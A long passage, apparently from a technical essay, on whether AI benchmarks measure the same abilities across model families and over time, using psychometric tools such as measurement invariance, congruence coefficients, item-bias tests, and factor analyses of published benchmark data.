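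Ordinary fine-tuning could easily produce unequal intercepts. Sühr and colleagues note that MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and only 303 on chemistry. If a developer tunes a model on legal questions and its accuracy on them rises by 20 points, its overall MMLU score rises by about 2.5 points. The same gain in chemistry would add only 0.4 points. The legal training would clearly not have raised the model's general intelligence, so Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot assume invariance between language models.

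Another difficulty is that analysts can estimate intercepts only relative to one another. Suppose family B scores 0.8 higher than family A on three tasks and 1.1 higher on a fourth, and every loading is 0.8. Two explanations fit these scores equally well. B's average ability could be higher by 1, with the fourth task favouring B by 0.3, or it could be higher by about 1.4, with the fourth task fair and the other three biased against B. Analysts usually prefer the explanation with the fewest biased tasks, which here is the first. But if B's developer had trained on material that helped equally with all four tasks, analysts would attribute the whole gain to ability.

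### Comparing two sets of loadings

A common measure of how similar a factor is in two groups is Tucker's congruence coefficient:

φ = Σab / √(Σa² × Σb²)

Here a and b are a task's loadings in the two groups, and the sums run over all tasks. The coefficient is 1 if one set of loadings is a positive multiple of the other.

Four tasks might have loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 in one family and 0.7, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.6 in another. The products add up to 0.56 + 0.56 + 0.12 + 0.12 = 1.36, and the squares add up to 1.53 in each family. The congruence is therefore 1.36/1.53, or 0.89, which many researchers would call fair similarity. But the third task depends heavily on the factor in the first family and hardly at all in the second, while the fourth does the opposite.

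The coefficient is high mainly because all the loadings are positive. The ordinary correlation between the two sets, which subtracts their averages first, is only 0.18. Nearly all AI benchmarks load positively on a general factor, so a congruence of about 0.9 is easy to get. Maimon and colleagues accepted an angle of 25° as strong similarity, which is equivalent to a congruence of 0.91, so the swap in this example would only just fail their test.

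*How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026), a study of how people ask chatbots for advice, notes that the conventional cut-offs for congruence are not calibrated against any distribution. It created a baseline by shuffling each column of its data separately and repeating the analysis. For AI benchmarks, this baseline would be too easy to beat because shuffling destroys the general factor. Shuffling the models' family labels would be better because it would show how much the loadings differ between random groups of models.

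Analysts should also avoid standardising each family separately before comparing loadings. Suppose a task's unstandardised loading λ is 0.8 and its leftover variance is 0.36 in both families, but the standard deviation of ability is 1 in one family and 0.5 in the other. Separate standardisation gives loadings of 0.80 and 0.55, although the task depends on the ability in the same way in both families.

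### Why the standard test is rarely possible

The standard test is a multi-group confirmatory factor analysis, with each model family as a group. The analyst first lets each family have its own loadings and intercepts, then forces the loadings to be equal across families, then the intercepts too, and checks how much the fit worsens at each step. Chaiken and colleagues used the same logic when they forced the correlations between Fleishman's factors to equal 1.

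Each family needs its own covariance matrix, which is the table of variances and covariances among its scores. With ten benchmarks, this matrix is singular unless the family has at least eleven models, because subtracting the average leaves at most n − 1 independent rows of scores from n models. When the matrix is singular, some weighted sum of the scores has no variance, and the usual estimation methods fail.

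Eleven models would still be far too few for stable results. A correlation of 0.6 among eleven models is compatible with a true value from about 0 to 0.88. With 200 independent models, the range shrinks to 0.50 to 0.68.

Few families are nearly that large. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) covers 77 base models from 21 families, an average of fewer than four per family. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* covers 285 models from 170 families, a count that is high partly because the paper treats the tuned versions of a model as a separate family. Leaderboards list more models, but most of their entries are near-copies. Paquin and Jain's sample of 1,000 models included 319 from the Llama family, but the whole sample came from only 50 combinations of base family and size.

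No published study seems to have tested ability scores from several model families for all three levels of invariance. Hardy and colleagues pooled the families in their factor analyses and estimated one set of loadings for all of them.

The closest studies use questionnaires. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) worked around the shortage of models by having each model simulate many people's answers to questions about how they manage their own learning. Parallel analysis gave four factors for Gemini, five each for Claude and Mistral, six for GPT and seven for LLaMa. These differences are evidence against configural invariance, although some of the variation could be due to chance.

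*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) had four models answer a Big Five questionnaire while imitating survey respondents, then compared their answers with those of real people. When the models received only demographic information, the expected personality structure held for Gemma and gpt-oss, but the researchers had to remove one question for DeepSeek and several for Qwen. These two studies show that models portray people differently, but not whether a coding benchmark measures the same ability in Qwen as in Gemma.

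### Leaving out one family

A simpler check is to drop one family, repeat the analysis and see whether the factors change. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) did this for a questionnaire on which 25 models from 17 developers described themselves. The lowest congruence between any of the five factors and its original version was typically 0.98. It fell to 0.61 when the researchers dropped OpenAI's models, so at least one factor depended heavily on those models.

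The 0.98 is only weak support for configural and metric invariance. Most of these developers had one or two models in the sample, so dropping one developer could hardly change the result. The check also shows only that the remaining families produce the same factors without the dropped family, not that the dropped family has those factors too.

A more demanding version would estimate the factors from all but one model family, then predict each of the excluded family's benchmark scores from its scores on the other benchmarks. If the predictions for a benchmark were always too low by the same amount, that would suggest the benchmark has a different intercept in that family, while an error that grew with ability would suggest a different loading.

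### Testing individual questions for family bias

Results on individual questions provide much more data than benchmark totals. An analyst can compare models of equal overall ability from two families and check whether one family does better on a particular question. Psychologists call this differential item functioning. If the advantage is the same at every level of ability, scalar invariance fails for that question.

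The Mantel–Haenszel method sorts the models into bands of similar ability and compares the two families' odds of a correct answer within each band. If 60% of one family's models in a band and 40% of the other's answer a question correctly, the odds are 1.5 and 0.67, a ratio of 2.25.

Paquin and Jain applied this method to MMLU with ten bands, using Llama as the comparison family. They found at least moderate bias in 30% of the questions for Yi, 43% for Mixtral and 45% for Solar. By the usual standard, "moderate" means the odds differ by a factor of about 1.5 or more. In all three families, the share of questions with this bias was about seven percentage points higher in science and mathematics than in other subjects.

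These percentages probably overstate the problem, because Paquin and Jain matched models on a single ability. If Yi models are better at maths but worse at law than Llama models of the same overall ability, the method will flag questions in both subjects, even though the difference in ability is real. And if most Solar models are near-copies descended from one base model, any question it happened to learn will look like a strength of the whole family.

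However, the method misses any bias that affects the entire test, because it matches the models using the test's own questions.

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, came closer to a direct test. They studied Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi models on five benchmarks and allowed for many dimensions of ability instead of one. Their equation is

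log odds of a correct answer = η + b + δ

where η is the contribution of the model's abilities, b is how easy the question is in general, and δ is how much easier it is for one family than for the average family. If scalar invariance held, every δ would be zero. The equation gives strong and weak members of a family the same δ, so it tests intercepts while assuming that the loadings are equal.

Zheng and Yang split the models into two equal groups so that no uploader appeared in both. They used one group to select the questions that differed least between families, keeping half of the questions at each difficulty level within each subject. They then rescored the other group on those questions and repeated the procedure with the groups swapped. The main comparison covered pairs of models from different families whose scores on the full set of questions were within one percentage point of each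 other.

| Benchmark | Pairs that changed order on low-bias questions | Pairs that changed order on random questions |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BBH | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

The last column shows how often pairs of models change order just because the test is shorter. On four of the five benchmarks, choosing low-bias questions reversed many more pairs than shortening alone did. A half-point lead on MMLU-Pro is therefore a poor reason to prefer one developer's model to another's.

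Differences between families explain only part of this. On those four benchmarks, close pairs within the same family also changed order more often on low-bias questions than on random ones, by about 10 percentage points. For pairs from different families, the excess was 7 to 18 points larger, for a total of 17 to 29 points. A different method of adjusting for ability reduced that total to between 8 and 23 points.

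Most of the larger differences remained. Only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs of models from different families changed order, and no family gained consistently across benchmarks. Particular families have advantages on individual questions, but these largely cancel out in a total score.

The values of δ were partly repeatable, with typical correlations between the two halves of 0.31 to 0.59, depending on the benchmark. These correlations probably overstate repeatability, because different uploaders often tune the same base model, so the halves are not fully independent. Zheng and Yang also had two language models compare the content of 250 high-bias questions with similar questions without the bias, and found no reliable difference. Exposure to similar questions in training could explain the bias, but Zheng and Yang had no way to check this.

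*RankLLM* (2026) looked for questions whose estimated difficulty came almost entirely from one model family's failures. With a threshold of 90%, it found only 246 among 35,550 questions, and 232 of those involved Qwen. A question could still be much harder for one family than for the others without reaching this threshold.

The way designers choose questions can also put one model family at a disadvantage. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark that includes grammar, used models from five developers to help select its questions. On questions selected without using a family's own model, grammar scores were 0.12 higher for Meta's models and 0.07 higher for DeepSeek's and xAI's, but hardly changed for OpenAI's and Google's. The noise in a single model's score is 0.03 to 0.04, so the Meta result in particular looks real. Models in the same family seem to share some grammatical weaknesses,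 and a benchmark built around those weaknesses will lower that family's intercept.

For whole benchmarks, the differences look small. In Hardy and colleagues' breakdown of leaderboard scores, combinations of architecture and benchmark account for 2.9% of the variance, or 3.7% after allowing for model size. If variance from benchmark difficulty is excluded from the total, the figures are about 5% and 7%. Both unequal intercepts and real differences in ability profiles would contribute to these figures. However, architecture is only a rough substitute for family, since two developers can train the same architecture on very different data.

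### Scaling laws with family effects

Another way to study families is to build their differences into a statistical model of performance. Ruan and colleagues wanted a single scaling law for models from many developers, which is difficult because some get much more performance than others from the same computing power. They proposed that a model in family f has a short list of capabilities S, which depend on its training compute C:

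S = θ_f log(C) + ν_f

Two parameters describe how efficiently a family turns compute into capability. θ_f is the rate at which each capability grows with compute, and ν_f is the capability's starting level. The weights that connect capabilities to benchmark scores are the same for every family, so a more efficient family has higher capabilities at the same compute, but the benchmarks measure those capabilities in the same way.

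Within each family, the main capability rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9). A high R² is weaker evidence of a linear trend when a family has only three or four models. With three models evenly spaced in log compute, any scores that rise overall and never fall give an R² of at least 0.75.

The better evidence for shared dimensions is that three components, with the same weights for all 21 families, explained 97% of the variance. This suggests that loadings and intercepts on these benchmarks differ little between families, although the components may have absorbed some of the differences. The third component mainly reflects programming, and the sample included families trained specifically on code, such as StarCoder and CodeLlama, so this component could partly be a marker for those families. The result supports configural invariance, but Ruan and colleagues mostly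 assumed metric and scalar invariance.

Their equation also shows how the standard test could mislead even if families were large enough. Suppose one benchmark measures only reasoning and another only knowledge, in every family. In family A, ten times more compute raises both abilities by 1. In family B, it raises reasoning by 1.5 and knowledge by 0.5. If the models within each family differ only in compute, the two benchmarks correlate perfectly in both families, and an analyst will find a single factor in each. Its loadings will be equal in A but have a ratio of 3 to 1 in B. The analyst will therefore reject metric invariance, although each benchmark measures the same ability in both families.

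*Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) also starts from the problem that a single scaling law usually fails across model families. It assumes that a few latent skills drive performance on all benchmarks, and pools data across benchmarks and families to predict how larger models will score. Successful predictions indirectly support shared dimensions and loadings, because the predicted score on a benchmark depends partly on other families' scores, which were used to estimate the skills behind it.

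*A Latent Variable Framework* develops this idea further. Each model has four abilities, θ, given by

θ = α + βx

where α is the level of the model's family on each ability and x contains the logarithm of its size, the logarithm of its training data and their product. The effects of size and data, β, are the same for every family, so a family can start higher but can't improve faster. The loadings and intercepts are also the same for every family. The researchers mention family-specific effects of size and data as future work, and a test of family-specific loadings would be just as useful.

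The estimates show how families can have different profiles even if the benchmarks work identically for all of them. Mathematical ability rose faster with training data (coefficient 0.77) than with model size (0.43), while common-sense reasoning rose faster with model size (0.84) than with training data (0.38). A developer that trains small models on a lot of text will therefore tend to produce a family that is relatively good at mathematics.

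When fitted to smaller models, the framework produced 95% prediction intervals that contained nearly all the actual scores of larger, held-out models from the same families. Most of the intervals were fairly narrow, though those for GPQA and MuSR were not. Shared loadings and intercepts therefore seem good enough for many forecasts.

However, the family levels in α can hide unequal intercepts. To give the abilities clear meanings, the researchers tied each one to a single benchmark, such as IFEval for instruction following. The chat versions of Yi-1.5 score much higher than the base versions on that ability and about the same on the others. Under the framework, this counts as a gain in ability. But a higher intercept on IFEval alone would raise the IFEval score just as much, and researchers could tell the two explanations apart only by testing the models on other tasks that need instruction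 following.

The two studies also disagree about the effect of instruction tuning, so fine details of a family's profile are not yet reliable. According to *A Latent Variable Framework*, *Sloth* found that instruction-tuned models were worse at reasoning, whereas its own results suggest that instruction tuning may slightly help with mathematics. Reasoning and mathematics aren't quite the same skill, but the studies' datasets overlap, so the disagreement may come from their statistical assumptions.

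### A component that separates Claude from GPT

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of the data behind its Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks. The first component is general capability and captures about half of the variance. The second contrasts two groups of benchmarks:

| Positive weight | Negative weight |
|---|---|
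| The Agent Company, office work (0.42) | VideoMME, questions about videos (−0.35) |
| OSUniverse, operating a computer (0.37) | VPCT, visual physics problems (−0.28) |
| OSWorld, operating a computer (0.35) | FrontierMath Tier 4, very hard mathematics (−0.26) |
| Factorio Learning Environment, building factories in a game (0.33) | |

A model scores high on this component if it is better at working as an agent, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than its general capability would suggest. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, from Sonnet 3.5 to Opus 4, and the five lowest were all OpenAI models, including GPT-5 and three versions of GPT-4o. The component's sign is arbitrary, so it could equally have been reversed and named after OpenAI.

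This may mean that agentic work is a separate ability on which Claude models were strong, in which case the families share the dimension and differ only in their levels of it. Alternatively, Claude models may have had a narrower advantage on these benchmarks, perhaps from training in similar software environments. In that case, the benchmarks have different intercepts for Claude and scalar invariance fails.

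Checking the correlations within each developer's models would help to decide whether the component reflects a shared ability. If OpenAI models that do unusually well on one agentic benchmark also do unusually well on the others, it probably does. If the benchmarks correlate only because Claude models score high on all of them and OpenAI models score low, the component mostly identifies the developer.

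The component may not be very stable. It was only borderline significant in a parallel analysis. Epoch AI also filled in each missing score using the five most similar models, which for a Claude model would often be other Claude models, so models in the same family could look more alike than they are. The ten models named above date from 2024 and 2025, and developers' priorities may have changed since.

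Epoch AI treats the component as slight evidence that general capability comes partly from developers working on many abilities at once. Anthropic focused on agentic coding, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. If one underlying ability determined every score, a developer could only raise or lower all the scores together. The inference is reasonable, but Epoch AI acknowledges that the component alone is not strong evidence for it.

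### Guessing when the answer is unknown

Some differences between developers are much larger than overall capability would explain. The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses its AA-Omniscience test to measure how often models guess when they don't know a fact. The guessing rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined to answer.

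*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reports a guessing rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Carbon ranked first on Artificial Analysis's overall index in late October and GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second in November, but their guessing rates differ by 48 points. Carbon scored nine points higher than Argon on the overall index but guessed slightly more often.

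GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 ran at maximum effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, so this isn't a clean comparison. More reasoning might make a model more likely to settle on an answer, and "high" may mean different things to different developers. Testing each model at several settings would show how much of the gap effort explains.

The guessing rate could reflect an ability, a disposition or both. A model might guess because it lacks the ability to recognise gaps in its knowledge, or because it is disposed to answer despite them. Training could change this disposition without changing the model's knowledge.

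Changing the penalty for wrong answers would help to separate them. If a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c points, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above c/(1 + c). With a penalty of 3 points, that threshold is 75%.

Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 30 wrong and declines 20. After researchers explain the penalty for wrong answers, it gets 48 right and 5 wrong. The model could evidently distinguish doubtful answers from reliable ones, so its earlier guessing was mostly a disposition. If its correct answers had instead fallen to 25 along with the errors, it would lack that ability.

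Even if it is only a disposition, guessing can make a benchmark measure knowledge differently in different families. Suppose a model knows a fraction k of the answers on a test with four options per question, and guesses at random on a fraction g of the rest. Its expected score is

k + g(1 − k)/4 = g/4 + (1 − g/4)k

The first term on the right is an intercept and the bracket is a loading, and both depend on g. If two models guessed on this test at the rates of GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, their intercepts would be 0.15 and 0.01 and their loadings 0.85 and 0.99. Because both the loadings and the intercepts would differ, neither metric nor scalar invariance would hold. If both models knew 60% of the answers, they would score about 66% and 60%. Forcing every model to answer every question would remove this particular difference, but it would also hide the guessing from anyone who needs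 to know about it.

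## What happens when training changes the dimensions

Loadings can differ between model families, and they can also change as one group of learners improves. In *Changes in Factor Structure of a Complex Psychomotor Test as a Function of Practice*, Fleishman and Hempel (1954) studied the Complex Coordination Test, in which the subject moves a stick and pedals like a pilot's to match patterns of lights. They factor-analysed scores from eight stages of practice together with scores from 18 other tests and found nine factors. With practice, the coordination test came to depend on fewer factors, and the factors that mattered late differed from those that mattered early.

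According to Ackerman (1989), in *Individual Differences in Learning and Cognitive Abilities*, Fleishman concluded from this and similar experiments that broad cognitive abilities matter most when people start a task, that perceptual and motor abilities matter more later, and that practice also produces a new ability specific to the task. For simple tasks, the evidence partly supports the first two conclusions. But the new ability disappeared when Ackerman reanalysed Fleishman's data with newer methods.

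Factor analysis can appear to reveal an ability specific to the task when there is none. Suppose people's ranking on a test drifts slowly during practice, so that scores at neighbouring stages correlate at 0.9, scores two stages apart at 0.81, and so on down to 0.48 between the first stage and the eighth. Two rotated components account for 90% of the variance. Loadings on one fall from about 0.9 at the first stage to 0.2 at the last, while loadings on the other rise from about 0.2 to 0.9. The rising component looks like an ability that people acquire through practice, even though the scores contain only a slow drift. If no outside test loads on it, the analyst will call it specific to the task.

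### Changed task or changed learner

In 1972, Alvares and Hulin compared two explanations for these shifts. Fleishman's was that practice changes the abilities the task requires. A beginner has to work out which movement each pattern of lights calls for, while an expert only has to make the movement quickly. Alvares and Hulin favoured the other explanation, that the learner's abilities change. They treated an ability as a person's current stock of relevant skills and knowledge, which grows during training, more in some people than in others. On this view, abilities are less lasting than Fleishman's definition implies.

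If performance at stage t depends on one ability, the factor equation is

x_t = λ_t f_t + e_t

Fleishman's explanation is that the loading λ changes, while Alvares and Hulin's is that the ability f changes. To distinguish them, researchers have to test abilities again after training, because both explanations predict that the early test will become less useful. In the table below, either the loading falls from 0.70 to 0.42, or it stays at 0.70 while people's abilities change so much that their old and new levels correlate at only 0.6.

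| Ability test | Stage of practice | Correlation if the task changes | Correlation if abilities change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | First | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Before training | Last | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| After training | First | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| After training | Last | 0.42 | 0.70 |

Dunham ran this experiment in 1974 with a tracking task. Hulin, Henry and Noon (1990), in *Adding a Dimension*, report that ability tests given after training predicted the last trial better than tests given before training, but not as well as the earlier tests had predicted the first trial. In the table's terms, the last number was between 0.42 and 0.70. Alvares and Hulin got similar results in 1973. Dunham concluded that changing abilities explained part of the decline and that there was no evidence for changing task requirements. The second conclusion seems too strong, since we would expect an intermediate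 result if both were changing.

Correlations that rise with practice are better evidence for Fleishman's explanation than correlations that fall. If people merely drifted away from their starting levels, a test given before training should predict their performance less and less well. But in Ackerman's reanalysis of three of Fleishman's tasks, arm movement speed became a better predictor with practice, while perceptual speed became a worse one. Hulin and colleagues mention a 1963 study in which, as Fleishman and Rich had expected, sensitivity to the position and movement of one's own body also became a better predictor, but they want the result replicated before relying on it.

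### How long ability tests keep predicting

Hulin and colleagues collected 54 series of correlations between an early measure, usually an ability test, and performance at three or more later times. The studies lasted from 8 minutes to nearly 22 years and covered tasks as different as laboratory tracking and flying. The correlation fell over time in 44 of the series, and the average change across all 54 was a drop of 0.15.

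The fall looks larger, with a median of 0.29, after corrections for changes in the spread of scores and for unreliable measurement, but this figure is doubtful. Only 14 series had enough information for both corrections, and one of those had an implausible drop of 1.21. In most studies, Hulin and colleagues also had to estimate reliability from the correlation between neighbouring trials. That correlation is low when measurement is poor, but also when people's ranking is changing, so the correction can treat real changes in ranking as measurement error.

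The decline is common but not universal. Across more than 20 law schools, admission test scores became worse at predicting grades over the three years of study, but undergraduate grades predicted third-year law grades about as well as first-year ones. Hulin and colleagues had no obvious explanation for the difference.

Ackerman's theory predicts when the decline should happen. It divides learning a skill into three phases. Someone learning to type begins by working out where the keys are and which finger to use, and differences between learners in this phase depend mostly on general ability. Then the movements become familiar, and perceptual speed matters most. Eventually the typist hardly has to think about the keys, and the remaining differences depend mostly on psychomotor ability.

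This sequence requires a consistent task, where the same signal always calls for the same response. If someone rearranged the keyboard every morning, typing would still require attention and general ability would still predict performance. Practice on consistent tasks also makes people perform more alike. In 24 short experiments, the standard deviation of performance times fell by an average of 34%.

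The theory also predicts that the importance of perceptual speed will rise and then fall. The three Fleishman tasks show only the fall, which Ackerman attributes to the tasks' simplicity, so they don't test the whole prediction.

Ackerman developed the theory for motor skills and explicitly excluded activities such as chess and solving physics problems, so it may not apply to AI benchmarks, but its idea about consistency could still be useful. A benchmark with thousands of similar questions gives developers consistent material to train on, so its scores may gradually depend less on general ability. ARC-AGI-3 requires a model to work out new rules in each game, so its scores should depend on general ability for longer. Researchers could check this by following both kinds of benchmark across several generations of models.

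### Four kinds of change in AI models

When AI scores rise, four different things may have happened to the dimensions behind them.

| Change | Possible example | Effect on an existing profile |
|---|---|---|
| Factor scores rise and loadings stay the same | New models reason better, and every benchmark rises in proportion to its loading on reasoning | The profile still works, and new models get higher levels |
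| A benchmark's loadings change | Models that used to recall the answers now work them out | Levels estimated from that benchmark are wrong |
| A new factor appears | Some models learn to operate a computer, which none could do before | The profile lacks a dimension |
| Factors merge or split | Developers start to train maths and coding together, and models that are good at one are now always good at the other | Two numbers in the profile now say the same thing |

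Suppose a science benchmark's loading on reasoning rises from 0.3 to 0.8. If a model is one unit above average in reasoning and average in everything else, an analyst who still uses the old loading will predict a score of 0.3 instead of 0.8. The error is larger when the analyst estimates reasoning from the score, because dividing 0.8 by 0.3 gives about 2.7 when the true value is 1.

A loading can also change just because scores approach a ceiling. In the simplest form of item response theory, an extra unit of ability raises a model's accuracy from 50% to 73%, but raises a model already at 95% to only 98%, even though the questions depend on the ability in the same way for both. An ordinary factor analysis of the percentages would therefore find a lower loading among the stronger models. Analysts should transform the scores, as Kearns did, or model individual answers before concluding that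 models have started to solve a benchmark differently.

New factors can be hard to distinguish from splits in existing ones. If reasoning training improves some models on competition maths but not on school maths, one analyst may say that a mathematical ability has split and another that a new ability has appeared. The correlations fit both descriptions, so the analyst should at least say which tasks became less correlated.

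Researchers can look for these changes by comparing base models with their tuned versions. Instruction-tuned models score higher on IFEval, but that doesn't show whether IFEval measures something different after tuning.

AI researchers could run a much better controlled version of Dunham's experiment. They could test about 50 unrelated base models on several reasoning tasks, then give one copy of each model the same reasoning training. The untrained copies would show how the models score without the training, whereas nobody can keep an unpractised copy of a person. People can also learn from taking a test, but a model with frozen parameters can't. If the trained models' new reasoning levels predict their scores on a benchmark through the old loadings, only their abilities have changed. If they don't, the benchmark's relation to those abilities has changed too.

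### The general factor from 2019 to 2025

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer looked for this kind of change in 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. The data cover 14 benchmarks, but only 246 of the 546 possible scores were available. The main comparison therefore uses four benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (writing code). Principal component analysis gave these results for the models that had all four scores:

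| Period | Models | Average correlation between benchmarks | Share of variance in the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Adding GPQA Diamond gives a similar fall between the two middle periods, from 92% to 77%, with seven models in each period. Krakauer attributes the earlier rise to all the developers scaling up similar models, and the fall to developers starting to specialise.

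The first and last rows provide almost no evidence, because so few models will almost always produce a large first component. Even if the four benchmarks were completely unrelated, the first component would account for an average of over 70% of the variance with three models and about 60% with four. Krakauer acknowledges that the apparent second factor in the last period is only suggestive. Parallel analysis didn't support a second factor in any of the seven datasets large enough to test.

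The middle rows are more informative, but the fall in the first component's share from 92% to 80% could easily have come from a narrower range of models. If the standard deviation of general ability were 45% smaller in the later period and nothing else changed, the average correlation would fall from 0.90 to 0.73, and the first component's share from about 92% to 80%.

There is good reason to expect a narrower range. The earlier period lasted 13 months and the later one six, and MATH scores rose by an average of 34 percentage points a year, so progress over time could inflate the correlations much more in the earlier period. Krakauer argues that models within a period are close enough in age for this progress to be negligible, but it does matter in these data, since subtracting the time trend from all 19 models with five scores lowers the first component's share from 90% to 77%.

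Changing the set of benchmarks can't directly explain the fall from 92% to 80%, because both periods include the same four, but it could still have an indirect effect. As models get close to full marks on a benchmark, noise makes up more of the remaining differences between their scores, which lowers the correlations. Developers also stop reporting old benchmarks, so the models with complete scores become a smaller and less typical group.

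The choice of benchmarks matters more for another of Krakauer's findings, that coding moved away from the general factor. HumanEval's weight on the first component was 0.54 in the four-benchmark analysis for April to September 2024, but 0.20 in an analysis of six benchmarks. Part of this drop comes from adding benchmarks, since equal weights would be 0.50 with four and 0.41 with six. The six-benchmark analysis also used different models. A fair test of whether coding had moved would use the same six benchmarks in both periods.

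Krakauer also reports that the general factor rotated by 6.4° when DeepSeek V3 entered the five-benchmark analysis, and interprets this as a change in what general intelligence means for AI. A 6.4° rotation corresponds to a congruence of 0.994 and is well within the 25° that Maimon and colleagues count as strong similarity. Removing DeepSeek V3 from the full sample rotates the factor by 5.6°, nearly as much. So the rotation comes mostly from one unusual model in a small sample.

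After removing the first component, Krakauer found an average correlation of −0.24 between the five benchmarks, and concluded that models gain in some capabilities at the expense of others. But removing a component on which all the benchmarks have about equal weight forces what remains of each model's scores to add up to roughly zero. If a model scores higher than the first component predicts on one benchmark, it must score lower than predicted on another. With five benchmarks, the average correlation must then be about −1/4, whether or not the trade-offs are real.

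One change in the remaining correlations might reflect a factor splitting. After the first component was removed, MATH and GPQA Diamond correlated at 0.92 in the earlier middle period but at 0.13 in the later one. The correlation would fall like this if reasoning once helped equally with both and newer training favoured one of them. With seven models, though, an observed correlation of 0.13 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.8. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* is right that analysts should follow the dimensions over time, but it has too little data to show that they changed.

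### Removing a skill on purpose

Developers can also deliberately change one part of a profile. Suppose a developer trains two versions of a new model, one on all its data and one without the cyberattack material. On a hacking test, the full version scores 90%, the filtered version 80% and the developer's previous model 30%.

The filtering doubled the failure rate, but the model kept most of its improvement over the previous one. This may be because the hacking test also depends on general programming and reasoning, which a developer can't remove without making the model much less useful. The filtering may have lowered a factor specific to hacking while the broader abilities stayed high.

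A single test can't establish this. If the filtered version is also worse at other hacking tasks but not at ordinary programming, the filtering probably lowered an ability that the hacking tasks share. If only this test's score fell, the change was in a narrower skill, perhaps familiarity with the kinds of attack the test uses. Neither result would show that the test's loadings had changed, because a loading describes a relationship across many models.

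The same change could create a factor in later data. If some developers remove cyberattack material and others don't, their models will differ on hacking tasks even when they are equally good at programming. An analyst might then find a hacking factor that was absent a year earlier, even though the tasks hadn't changed. Safety teams would have a new reason to report hacking ability separately.

### Rising scores in people

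People's scores on intelligence tests rose by about three IQ points per decade during the 20th century, a trend called the Flynn effect. In *Confirming the Cognition of Rising Scores*, Fox and Mitchum (2014) asked whether equal scores meant the same thing in different generations. They compared 511 people born between 1899 and 1920 with 723 born between 1921 and 1940, all aged 58 to 79 when tested. The later-born group scored 0.38 standard deviations higher, or about six IQ points.

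The tests asked people to continue series of letters, months or days. In a series like *aybycydy*, the next letter is *e*, and the repeated *y* makes the pattern easy to spot. In *abbacddceff*, the answer is also *e*, but the solver has to see that each group of four repeats its second letter and then returns to its first. Fox and Mitchum predicted that later generations would be especially good at more abstract patterns like the second.

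They classified all 60 questions in advance by how much abstraction they required. In simplified form, their statistical model was

log odds of a correct answer = g + ka − δ

where g is a person's general level on the tests, a is their additional ability with abstract patterns, and δ is the question's difficulty. The number k is 0, 1 or 2, depending on how abstract the question is. If a single score were enough to compare the generations, people with the same g should have had the same a on average. The later group had a higher a, and chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

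So measurement invariance failed when a single score had to describe both groups. An analyst who saw only the totals could tell that scores had risen, but not that the later group did better on some kinds of question than its general level predicted. Rising averages for AI models could hide the same pattern.

Fox and Mitchum used the same values of k for both groups, and the model fitted reasonably well. This suggests that adding a second dimension can sometimes repair a test that fails with one, although they didn't check this by estimating the values separately for each group. The result looks like a change in how the questions relate to ability when the model has one dimension, but like an ordinary rise in the level of abstraction when it has two. The number of dimensions the analyst allows can therefore affect whether training appears to have changed a benchmark's loadings or only a model's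 abilities.

Their method would suit the invented stories about people swapping objects. Before testing new models, a researcher could classify the stories by number of swaps and amount of filler. If new models beat older ones at the same overall level mainly on stories with many swaps, the ability to track changes has improved more than the total score indicates. Testing a prediction this specific requires fewer models than searching through every possible change in the loadings.

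### Keeping a list of dimensions up to date

The analyst only has to retest the models if their abilities change and the loadings don't, but has to revise the scales as well if the loadings or dimensions change. A developer or testing organisation can tell which case applies by repeating a few checks.

A programme that measures AI abilities should start with a set of anchor tasks that stay the same from year to year and are kept out of training data. Each dimension needs several anchors at different levels of difficulty, so that some remain informative when others become too easy. Without anchors, standardising each year's scores would give every generation an average of 0 and hide all progress between generations.

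Suppose two anchor tasks have loadings of 0.8 and 0.5 on reasoning, and new models' average scores on them are higher by 0.8 and 0.5 old standard deviations. Dividing each gain by its loading gives a rise of 1 in reasoning for both tasks. If scores on a third anchor with a loading of 0.6 have risen by 1.5, the implied rise is 2.5. The analyst should find out whether that task leaked into training data or now depends on something else, and leave it out of the link between the years until the cause is clear.

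Old models are useful anchors too. The organisation should rerun some of them whenever it changes the harness or the grader. If a frozen model's score rises by five points, the measurement has changed.

The next step is to re-estimate the factors in overlapping time windows, such as 2025 to 2026 and 2026 to 2027. The windows should contain similar numbers of independent models with a similar spread of overall ability. Otherwise, the results could have the same problem as the 92% and 80% figures. No window length is ideal, because a short window may contain too few models and a long one mixes generations of models. The analyst can estimate how much change chance alone produces by shuffling the models between windows many times, keeping related models together, and rerunning the analysis after each shuffle.

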